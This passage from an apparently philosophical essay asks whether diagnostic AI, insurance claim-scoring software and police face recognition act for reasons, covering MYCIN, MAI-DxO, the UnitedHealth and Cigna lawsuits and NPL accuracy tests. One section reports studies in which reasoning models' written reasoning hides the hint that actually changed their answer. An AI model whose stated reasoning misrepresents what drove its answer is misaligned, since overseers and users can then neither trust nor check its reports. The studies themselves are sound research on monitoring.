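|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | Positive | 0.18 | Treats | 0 | 0 |
| Ill | Negative | 0.02 | Doesn't treat | 100 | 2.0 |
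| Healthy | Positive | 0.08 | Treats | 20 | 1.6 |
| Healthy | Negative | 0.72 | Doesn't treat | 0 | 0 |

The test lowers the expected loss from 16 to 3.6, so it is worth up to 12.4. The doctor should order it if its price, discomfort and delay add up to less than that.

The test is useful to the doctor only because it can change what she does. A positive result raises the chance of disease to 0.18/0.26, or about 69 per cent, and a negative one lowers it to 0.02/0.74, or about 3 per cent. The treatment threshold for these costs is 1/6, so she would treat after a positive result but not after a negative one. With a much worse test, whose sensitivity and specificity were only 55 per cent, a positive result would raise the chance to about 23 per cent and a negative one would lower it to about 17.0 per cent, still just above 1/6. She would treat either way, so that test would be useless for deciding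 on treatment, even though it would give her some information about the patient.

This distinguishes two kinds of system that choose tests. A system that picks whichever test most reduces its uncertainty might order the 55 per cent test if it were the only one left, while a system that makes the comparison above would not. Both choose a means to an end, but the first system's end is knowing what the patient has, and the second's is the least harm to the patient.

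The comparison looks very much like reasoning about means. The program represents what each of several possible actions would lead to and how bad that would be, then selects the test for the sake of the treatment decision. But one can object that "this test is worth 12.4" is a statement of fact, which a statistician with no part in the patient's care could calculate. Anscombe would presumably say that the calculation becomes practical only when someone uses it to get something done.

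A more troublesome objection is that a hospital could do the calculation in advance. If the 90 per cent test itself does no harm, and *p* is the chance of disease, then testing first leads to an average harm of 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*. That is less than the harm from doing nothing, 100*p*, when *p* is above about 0.02, and less than the harm from treating at once, 20(1 − *p*), when *p* is below about 0.64. The hospital can therefore give a classifier two thresholds, so that it outputs "do nothing" below 0.02, "test" from there up to 0.64, and "treat" above that. This classifier makes the same choices as the calculating program, but it doesn't represent harm or compare options, so the staff who derived the thresholds have done the practical reasoning.

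A change in the situation shows the difference between a program that calculates and the classifier. If the only available test now has side effects that cost 15, testing first costs 18.6 on average for our patient, compared with 16 for treating her at once. The calculating program will treat her at once if someone tells it about the side effects. The classifier will keep ordering the test until somebody changes its thresholds. The calculating program seems like a pocket calculator for means-end reasoning only if a person has to carry out every answer. If it orders the test, takes in the result and then goes on to treatment, it is hard to say which part of means-end reasoning is missing.

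### MYCIN

Programs have chosen their own questions since the 1970s, when Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford developed MYCIN to advise doctors on bacterial infections. MYCIN had several hundred rules, written by hand, of the form "if the organism has these features, there is some evidence that it is of this type". The program started with the goal of recommending a treatment and worked backwards. Choosing a drug required information about which organisms were likely, so it searched for rules for identifying organisms. Applying one of those rules might require information about where a sample came from, and if no other rule could establish that, the program prompted the doctor for it.

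Aristotle's man makes his coat in this order. MYCIN also had a version of Anscombe's question. When the program asked for information, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the goal that rule served, and so on up the chain. The program also chose drugs to cover all the likely organisms without first settling on one, as it should if the end is treating the patient.

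MYCIN did well in a small test. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues had eight specialists judge prescriptions for ten meningitis cases without knowing who or what had written them. The specialists rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of the Stanford faculty. Hospitals never adopted the program for routine care.

MYCIN could answer WHY only to a limited depth, though. William Clancey, who tried to build a teaching program on top of it, found that many of its rules left out their justification. One rule excluded tetracycline for children under eight because the drug stains growing teeth, but the rule didn't include that reason, so MYCIN could not have made an exception for a child whose life was in danger. MYCIN did some reasoning about means itself, but it also relied on reasoning its developers had already done.

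### Systems that choose questions and tests

Language models now do the same sort of work without hand-written rules. In June 2025, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft described MAI-DxO, a diagnostic "orchestrator", in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a kind of game. The player sees a short description of the patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another language model holds the full case and reveals only the findings the player asks for. Each test and each visit has a price.

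The orchestrator prompts a language model to play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diseases with their probabilities, the second picks tests that would best distinguish between them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the others for errors. The five agree on the next step.

The orchestrator, running on OpenAI's o3 model, named the right disease in about 80 per cent of cases, and its tests and visits cost about $2,400 per case. Twenty-one practising doctors averaged about 20 per cent, at a cost of nearly $3,000 per case. The o3 model alone was almost as accurate as the orchestrator, but at a cost of about $7,850 per case. A more expensive setting of the orchestrator reached 85.5 per cent accuracy.

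The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they could not use the search engines, textbooks and colleagues they could consult at work. The journal also chooses cases because they are unusual. None of the patients was healthy, so the experiment couldn't show how often the system would send people with a passing headache for a scan. When the player asked for a test that the real patient never had, the model with the case file made up a plausible result.

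The most relevant result here is the gap in cost between o3 alone and the orchestrator. It suggests that a system can be very good at identifying diseases but wasteful in how it does so, and that designers can improve its choice of means separately. But the game rewarded correct diagnoses and low spending, and it included no treatment and no patient who might get worse in the meantime. The orchestrator chose means to the end of identifying the disease at a reasonable price, and a test that distinguished two incurable diseases counted for as much as one that led to a cure.

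Google's AMIE, a language model for medical conversations, mostly chooses which questions to ask, rather than which tests to order. In a study that Tao Tu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, AMIE and 20 primary care doctors used text chat to interview actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy. Doctors don't normally take a history by typing, which probably counted against them. A later version of AMIE added a component that plans investigations and treatment over several visits and revises the plan as results arrive. This version is closer to Bratman's picture, because what the system decides at one visit shapes its reasoning at the next.

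In 2026 Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published a study with real patients. A hundred people chatted with AMIE before an appointment, while clinicians watched each conversation and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 per cent of cases. Assessors rated its diagnoses about as good as the doctors', but judged the doctors' plans for the next steps more practical and more cost-effective. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether anyone's health improved. It is still interesting that AMIE roughly matched the doctors on diagnoses but not on plans, although the doctors had also met the patients in person.

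A doctor still decided what happened to each patient in Boston, and the orchestrator ordered its tests from another program. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) discusses networks of programs that might order tests or adjust doses themselves, so that the network "acts, not merely informs". According to the paper, the debate is mostly about plans so far, and only a few such networks are being trialled. The move from informing to acting would matter a great deal to someone who thinks practical reasoning must end in action. On the view that it ends in an intention, a system that settles on a test and plans around it might already be reasoning practically, even if a doctor has to sign the order.

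### Reasons why a system behaves and reasons for which it acts

Even a system that orders tests might not do so for reasons. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why something behaves as it does from the reasons for which it acts. Oversleeping can explain why someone missed a lecture without being a consideration they acted on, but someone who sees a doctor because they constantly oversleep does act on it. A robot's programming and surroundings always explain why it behaves as it does. Sandis asks whether a robot can also act on considerations that it takes to favour what it does.

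In their 2015 article "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons", Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that autonomous weapons can't act for reasons. They imagine a racist who joins an army because he longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but who kills only enemy soldiers whom the laws of war allow him to kill. They think there is still something wrong with sending him, because he acts for the wrong reasons. An autonomous weapon, on their view, also fails to act for the right reasons, since it acts for no reasons at all. They consider two accounts of acting for a reason, one requiring a belief and a desire and the other requiring the agent to take some fact to count in favour of the action, and they argue that the weapon meets neither requirement.

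The argument carries over to a diagnostic system only in part. Most of us would rather be treated by a doctor who cares whether we live, but if a blood test is accurate we don't mind that the analyser has no motives. The claim that machines can't act for reasons at all matters more here. A functionalist will reply that this claim is circular. If a belief is whatever plays a certain causal role, we have to look at the machine before we can say that it has no beliefs.

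We might look at whether a system changes its orders when the medical grounds for them change. The dye that radiologists inject for some scans can harm failing kidneys, so doctors often check the kidneys first. Suppose a system orders a kidney test before such a scan, and the doctor then switches to a scan without dye. If the system cancels the test, and would reinstate it if the dye came back, the danger to the kidneys functions as a reason for the system. If it orders the test anyway, because patients in its training data who had scans usually had one, the danger only explains the system's behavior indirectly, because it led earlier doctors to order the test and the system copies them.

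Purves and his colleagues could answer that responding to a danger isn't the same as taking it to count in favour of a test. That is true, since even a smoke alarm responds to danger. The functionalist can ask for more, for example that the system give the danger less weight when the scan is urgent and look for another way to protect the kidneys. But if the critic insists that the system must think of the danger *as a reason*, then dogs and toddlers probably don't act for reasons either, and the requirement is too strong for the minimal agents Köhler has in mind. It may be right for moral agents. *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* describes psychological conceptions of moral agency that require an agent to respond to moral reasons and be able to justify its moral judgments.

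In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney build on Anscombe and reject the functionalist's approach altogether. They hold that people learn to give reasons among others who share a world of meaning with them, and that an AI system's explanations, however convincing, only simulate this because the system isn't conscious. That may be a fair point about explaining oneself to others, but it is less clear that it bears on what moved the system. A dog can't explain itself, yet it goes to the door because it has heard its owner's car.

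### Written reasoning as evidence

Unlike dogs, language models readily produce explanations. Many write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, such as "the weight loss and night sweats suggest lymphoma, so the next step is a biopsy". This text may not record the reasons for which the model recommends a biopsy. MYCIN answered WHY by displaying the rule it was applying at that moment, but there is no guarantee that a language model's text is connected to its answer in the same way.

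In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in about 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. In the other cases, the reasoning typically presented another route to the same answer.

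People can also be wrong about why they chose something. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose among identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none of them mentioned its position. We can't always take shoppers' word for what their reasons were, but we don't conclude that they never act for reasons.

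Later work suggests that a model's written reasoning is more reliable on hard problems. In August 2025, researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing to use them. The written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. A remark about a professor's opinion can affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning, but a model usually can't do a long calculation without writing it out.

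A 2026 paper by Siddharth Boppana and colleagues, *Reasoning Theater*, found something similar. The researchers trained simple programs, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing. On easy factual questions, the probes could often predict the answer near the beginning, although the text went on as if the question were still open. On difficult science questions, they could predict it only much later, and points where the text changed course tended to match changes in the model's internal activity.

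Many diagnostic cases are easy enough that a model may reach its answer before it writes out any reasoning. If a patient's notes already say "GP suspects lymphoma", the model may settle on lymphoma at once and then write a careful argument from the weight loss and the sweats. The argument could still be sound, and a doctor could rightly rely on it as a case for the biopsy, whatever led the model to its answer. To find out whether the symptoms also influenced the answer, she could run the case again without the GP's remark, and then with the remark but without the symptoms.

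## From score to decision in insurance

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay can't rerun her claim with one fact removed, as a doctor who doubts a diagnostic model can do with a case. She gets a letter with a reason and a deadline for appealing, and she may not know whether a program had any part in the decision. Whether anything other than a person acted on her claim depends on how the insurer handled it between receiving the form and sending the letter.

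### From the form to the letter

The claim for a knee operation scored 0.83, above the insurer's threshold, so the program marked it for denial. A nurse or doctor may have opened the file before the insurer sent its letter. If the patient appeals, somebody will read the file, often with more documents from her surgeon. Insurers call the process prior authorisation when the surgeon must ask for approval before operating.

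Applications for cover work similarly. A life insurer's program might predict how likely an applicant is to die during the policy term, and a rule then turns the prediction into a premium, a refusal or a request for a medical examination.

People who complain that AI denies claims may be talking about different kinds of programs. Some forecast, for example, how many days a patient will need in a nursing home. Others apply the terms of the policy, such as by checking whether the insurer covers a procedure for a given diagnosis. Both kinds can end by showing a number or a flag on somebody's screen. A denial is automatic only if the insurer has set up its system to send the denial letter based on that output, without anyone judging the case further. An insurer could switch from automatic to supervised denials by hiring a reviewer, without changing the program.

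### nH Predict and the length of a stay

nH Predict is a forecasting program. It belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after hospital for Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their Medicare benefits. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, a critic's account of the litigation, describes how the program compares a new patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. It also tells the story of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, aged 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

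The families who sued in November 2023 allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors to end such stays. UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve a longer stay but can't deny one. If a coordinator can't tell whether the stay is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians decides, without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators do use the program to help decide when to review a stay.

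No court has yet decided which account is right. In her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota did not decide whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage determinations, leaving that question for later in the case. She ordered the company to hand over documents on how the program works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians, but not the program's source code. Her *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class, and the case will not be ready for trial before December 2027.

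Even on UnitedHealth's account, the forecast could affect who loses cover, because it suggests dates for reviews and cover can end at any review. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each review has a one in ten chance of ending a patient's cover. Her chance of losing it during her stay would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent, with three reviews and 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent, with seven. Coordinators can override the suggested dates, but a program that made them review more often could increase denials even if the physicians never saw its forecasts.

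More seriously, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep stays within 1 per cent of the days the program had projected, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce records of how it evaluates, pays and disciplines its coordinators, so the plaintiffs may be able to find out whether the allegation is true.

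If naviHealth's managers did set this target, it reversed the forecast's direction of fit. Normally, if the program predicts a 20-day stay and the patient stays 25 days, the prediction is wrong. Under the target, staff are supposed to change the stay to match the prediction, as Anscombe's shopper changes his basket to match his list. The program prints "20" in either case. The goal of a 20-day stay would be naviHealth's, since its managers set the target and its staff work towards it. The forecasts would also look more accurate than they were, because a stay that staff cut off on day 20 is recorded as a 20-day stay.

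### What the appeals establish

The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate, as CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* reported. The figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint, about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure isn't an error rate for all denials. It also isn't an error rate for the forecasts, which would require comparing the predicted days with the days patients needed.

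Better figures come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general. It covers requests in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The 19 insurers in the review denied 12 per cent of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially refused some people medically necessary care.

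Of every 1,000 denials, then, patients appealed 180 and won about 171. Nobody looked again at the other 820, so the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17 per cent, if all 820 were correct, to about 99 per cent, if none were. Appeals alone can't narrow this range, and even the lower figure assumes that every reversal corrected a mistake. Some insurers may have reversed a reasonable denial because the surgeon sent in a missing document.

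naviHealth denied 14 per cent of the requests it handled, compared with 11 per cent where insurers reviewed requests themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of its appealed denials. The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* described this as a finding about companies that use the algorithm. But the inspector general compared contractors, and the summary of the findings doesn't mention nH Predict. UnitedHealth also says that coordinators stopped using the program for prior authorisation in May 2023, a year before the period in question. If so, the figures are evidence about naviHealth's reviewing but not about the program.

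Another reason for caution is that naviHealth evidently denies plenty of care without using nH Predict. It denied 73 per cent of requests for long-term hospitals and 68 per cent for rehabilitation hospitals, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, and UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the program for either. Those settings may simply have stricter criteria. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed only 36 per cent of the appealed denials for long-term hospitals.

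Elkins also cited an October 2024 report in which Senate staff found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth began using the company and the program at the same time, so we can't tell which of them caused the increase.

### PxDx and the doctor's signature

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", applies coverage terms. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna describes a process that speeds up payment for covered services and picks out claims whose diagnosis codes don't meet its coverage policy. A medical director can then approve the denial after reviewing the codes, the policy and other basic information from the claim. On this description, PxDx may not involve machine learning, because a table of accepted codes would be enough to pick out those claims.

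The dispute is about what the doctors did. Patrick Rucker and colleagues at ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The plaintiffs repeat the 1.2-second figure and say the doctors only rubber-stamped the denials. Cigna says the figure is inaccurate and that the process let doctors rely on policies based on good evidence.

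How long a doctor needs to review a claim depends on what there is to judge. If coverage depends only on whether two codes match, the people who wrote the policy made the decision. A longer review would add nothing, and the doctor's signature is a formality. If a patient's history could justify an exception, the doctor should have made the decision but, if the allegation is true, didn't, because nobody can open the patient's records in 1.2 seconds.

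Counting how often reviewers disagree with a program is a better check than timing them, but it can mislead too. A careful doctor who reads every file may agree with an accurate program 98 per cent of the time. A doctor who never reads the files will agree 100 per cent of the time, and the two are hard to tell apart in the records. An insurer could distinguish them by adding some claims that the program had wrongly marked for denial to their files. The careful doctor would catch most of them. Neither side in the nH Predict or PxDx litigation has published such a test, or even a reliable rate of disagreement.

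A patient may also be unable to show that the program handled her claim. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled that three of the plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). He let other plaintiffs proceed with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run a benefit plan in its members' interests.

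Only two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October 2026, they asked to represent a class of 3 million Cigna members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). There has been no trial.

### WISeR

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required prior authorisation. Since 1 January 2026 it has been testing wider use of it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington under a six-year pilot called WISeR. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending their reviews prevent, so they have a financial reason to reject requests, although the payment also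 depends on the quality of their work.

Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* quotes Medicare's assurance that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that denial rates are inappropriately high. It sued in March 2026, saying the Medicare agency hadn't answered its request for records on the model's design, safeguards and performance. Medicare's assurance describes how the process should work, but not how long the clinicians take or how often they disagree with the software, which are the facts in dispute over PxDx.

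### Who decided, according to the law

Both lawsuits are now more about who made the decision than whether the patients should have had the care. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining question was whether the company had kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Judge Drozd likewise relied on Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Cigna says he also found nothing in the plans that required the company to cover the claims or barred it from using PxDx to identify them.

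So a denial can be right about coverage and still be a breach, because the wrong party made it. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance, because their premiums were supposed to pay for review by clinicians.

Several states have put the same requirement into law. California has long allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. Since January 2025, its law has also stated that an algorithm "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a denial, even partly, and Arizona requires a medical director to exercise independent judgment. For Medicare Advantage, federal guidance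 from 2024 allows an insurer to use a program's forecast of how long a patient will stay, but not to end the stay based on the forecast alone.

State laws leave large gaps because they mostly don't apply to Medicare Advantage or to employers who pay their workers' medical bills themselves. Norman and Tahir report in *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* that the Trump administration is also trying to override state regulation of AI.

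Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, but the rules for health data are stricter. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can contest the result and insist on human intervention, though the regulation doesn't require the human to be a doctor.

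In December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice addressed how two companies might avoid Article 22 by splitting the work. One would produce a score and say that it decided nothing, and the other would use the score and say that an employee made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained the method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions.

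The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court reasoned that treating only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in the woman's protection, because the lender wouldn't have the information she wanted and SCHUFA wouldn't have to provide it.

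The same reasoning would cover a firm that sold risk scores to life insurers. If naviHealth operated in Europe, a court would have to ask how strongly its physicians drew on the forecast, and UnitedHealth says they don't draw on it at all. The signature in a process like PxDx might not help Cigna much either, because European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

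### Legal decisions without an agent

The SCHUFA ruling doesn't show that the scoring program is an agent. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same woman's score to two lenders. One refuses everyone with a low score, while the other gives the score little weight and looks mainly at her bank statements. Under the Court's test, producing the score is a decision in the first case but not in the second. The program does the same thing in both cases, and whether it has a goal can't depend on how a lender later uses the score.

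Things without intentions often have legal effects. If a policyholder's premium goes unpaid for thirty days, her policy may lapse without anyone deciding to end it. In some places, officials break a tied election by drawing lots, so a slip of paper determines who sits on the council. Conversely, a clerk who drafts a denial letter is acting, but she hasn't denied anything until someone with authority sends it.

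A law can forbid an algorithm to "deny" care without implying that algorithms can do so, just as a by-law can say that lorries shall not enter a street after dark without being addressed to the lorries. California's rule governs health plans, and the duties under the GDPR fall on the body that determines why and how it processes the data. The law does usually attribute a decision to an agent, but here that agent is the company.

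### Which arrangements are agents

Applied to these systems, Köhler's conditions and the test for practical reasoning give the following results. The last column uses Nyholm's kinds of agency.

| Arrangement | Represents the case | Has a goal | Reasons about what to do | Intervenes | Kind of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict's forecast on its own | Yes, loosely | No | No | No | None |
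| PxDx or WISeR software, with a clinician who decides | Yes, loosely | No sign of one | No sign of it | No | None |
| A program whose output sends the denial | Yes, loosely | Doubtful | No | Only by sending the letter | None, or barely basic |
| Software that pursues each claim until it is closed | Yes | Yes, a closed file | A little | Yes | Basic, and often supervised |
| The insurer, with its staff and targets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All four, if groups can be agents |

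The entry for WISeR is provisional because little about its software is public. If the clinicians turned out to be signing whatever the software proposed, WISeR would move down, but only to the next row.

A program that sends denials has some of what Dung calls efficacy, since a denial leaves the patient owing money or unable to have her operation. But the program still doesn't work towards anything. If the letter goes to an old address, or a doctor reverses the denial on appeal, the program does nothing about it.

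Among the programs, the best candidate for agency is claims software that follows up on open files. Suppose the insurer's software keeps every file open until someone has paid or denied the claim. It writes to the surgeon for a missing code, writes again after ten days, and then tries the hospital's billing office. It represents the file's current state, has a goal state, and uses different means to reach it, which is enough for basic agency. If it may not close a file with a denial until a doctor has judged the case, its agency is also principled, because it pursues its goal under a rule that forbids the quickest route. Its agency is supervised because the staff can stop it. It lacks responsible agency because it can't justify its actions to a patient.

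This doesn't make the claims software the kind of agent the plaintiffs allege, a machine that decided they didn't need care. The software has no goal concerning anyone's care, and a wrongful denial closes a file as well as a payment does.

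## From match to police action in face recognition

Claims software can send its own letters, but a police officer has to stop the person whom facial recognition software flags in the street. The officer usually has little information besides the software's alert.

### How a live match works

The software searches each frame of video for faces. It crops each one, then rotates and scales the image so that the eyes are in a standard position. A neural network then converts the image into a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers. Developers have trained the network to give similar vectors to pictures of the same person and dissimilar vectors to pictures of different people. The police have already run the photographs on their watchlist through the same network.

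A common measure of how similar two vectors **a** and **b** are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

Suppose each vector had only two numbers. A passer-by with the vector (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.96 to a wanted man with (0.8, 0.6), and of 0.60 to another with (1, 0). If the threshold were 0.64, the software would raise an alert for the first wanted man but not the second. Vendors scale their scores differently, so a threshold for one product can't be applied to another.

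The alert puts the camera's picture next to the watchlist photograph, and an officer compares them. Even a correct match doesn't settle what the officers should do next. The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes the process at an operation in Victoria in 2026. The software alerted an officer in a control van, and officers nearby approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later said the alert concerned court restrictions on him, not an arrest warrant. Half an hour later, after another alert, officers handcuffed a different man.

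### What the tests found

The latest independent test of a live system is *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory used video from 2022 in which 401 actors, extras and police cadets walked past cameras among ordinary shoppers in London and Cardiff. When the watchlist included these volunteers' photographs, Corsight's software picked them out on 89 per cent of their walks, at a threshold of 55 on its own scale. To measure false alerts, the laboratory removed the photographs, so that any alert for a volunteer was an error. It estimated that a watchlist of 18,000 photographs would produce one false alert for every 5,700 people.

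London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses software from a different company, NEC. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) had tested this software earlier on the same volunteers. The software also found 89 per cent of them at a threshold of 0.6 or above, according to a police statement quoted by Sims. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* gives the software's false-match rate as one in 6,000 people when the watchlist has 10,000 photographs.

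These rates depend on the length of the watchlist because every extra photograph is another chance of a false match. One false alert per 5,700 people, each compared with 18,000 photographs, is about one error in 100 million comparisons. The Corsight estimate is also rough, because the laboratory ran the software with about 180,000 photographs and divided the resulting rate by ten, and because at threshold 55 that rate came from only seven false alerts, involving three volunteers.

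At threshold 55 the software found black men 94 per cent of the time and white men 86 per cent, a difference the laboratory didn't consider statistically significant. But false alerts differed significantly at threshold 50. Black women set off a false alert on 2.67 per cent of their walks, while white volunteers never did. With 18,000 photographs on the watchlist, the rate for black women would be about one in 375, and College of Policing guidance suggests keeping false alerts below one in 1,000. The laboratory therefore judged the software inequitable at 50 with a watchlist of that size, but equitable at 55. The judgement about 55 is weaker than it sounds, because three people are too few to reveal much of a difference even if there is one.

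### False alerts in a crowd

Suppose *N* people pass the camera and *W* of them are on the watchlist. If the software finds a fraction *h* of the wanted people and falsely flags a fraction *f* of the others, the share of alerts that are correct is

*Wh* / (*Wh* + (*N* − *W*)*f*).

On the Corsight figures, the software produces about 3.5 false alerts in a crowd of 20,000. If ten wanted people are in the crowd, it should find about nine of them, and 72 per cent of its alerts will be correct. If only one is there, the share falls to 20 per cent, although the software's accuracy has not changed.

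In an extreme case of this, British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial at London railway stations between February and July 2026, and the system raised one alert, which was false (Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). The false-alert rate was excellent, at less than one in 500,000 faces, even though the only alert was wrong.

The Metropolitan Police's results look very different. The rows of its log from 6 January to 16 October 2026 add up to about 2,880 alerts from 4.6 million faces. The Met recorded 17 of the alerts as false, so by its own count over 99 per cent were correct. It classed about fifty more as true but unconfirmed, and even if all of those were wrong, about 98 per cent would be correct. One reason the share is so high is that the Met takes its cameras to places where wanted people pass fairly often, roughly one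 for every 1,600 faces.

At one false alert per 5,700 people, though, 4.6 million faces would have produced about 800 false alerts rather than 17. The Met's threshold of 0.64 probably explains much of the gap, since raising the threshold by 3.5 points in the Corsight test halved the number of false alerts. Officers also have to notice that an alert is false before they can record it as false.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts for the year to September 2025. Officers didn't stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged. They spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested none of them.

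Eight of the ten people who set off false alerts were black, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, and the Met said the imbalance wasn't statistically significant. Whether it was depends on the racial makeup of the crowd. If half the crowd was black and everyone was equally likely to set off a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be black about 5 per cent of the time. If a quarter of the crowd was black, this would happen about once in 2,400 times. The watchlist could also be responsible, because a black passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it if it contains many black people. The ten cases can't show which explanation is right, but the search for one should continue.

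### Searching stored images

Police can also start with a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's camera, and search a database of old photographs. The search returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity, which an investigator reviews. Unless the police set a minimum similarity score, somebody will be at the top of the list even if the right person isn't in the database.

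Britain's Police National Database has had the more serious problem with bias. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that, in a laboratory test at a low threshold setting, the database's search software produced false positives for 5.5 per cent of black subjects, 4.0 per cent of Asian subjects and 0.04 per cent of white subjects. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then lowered it after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

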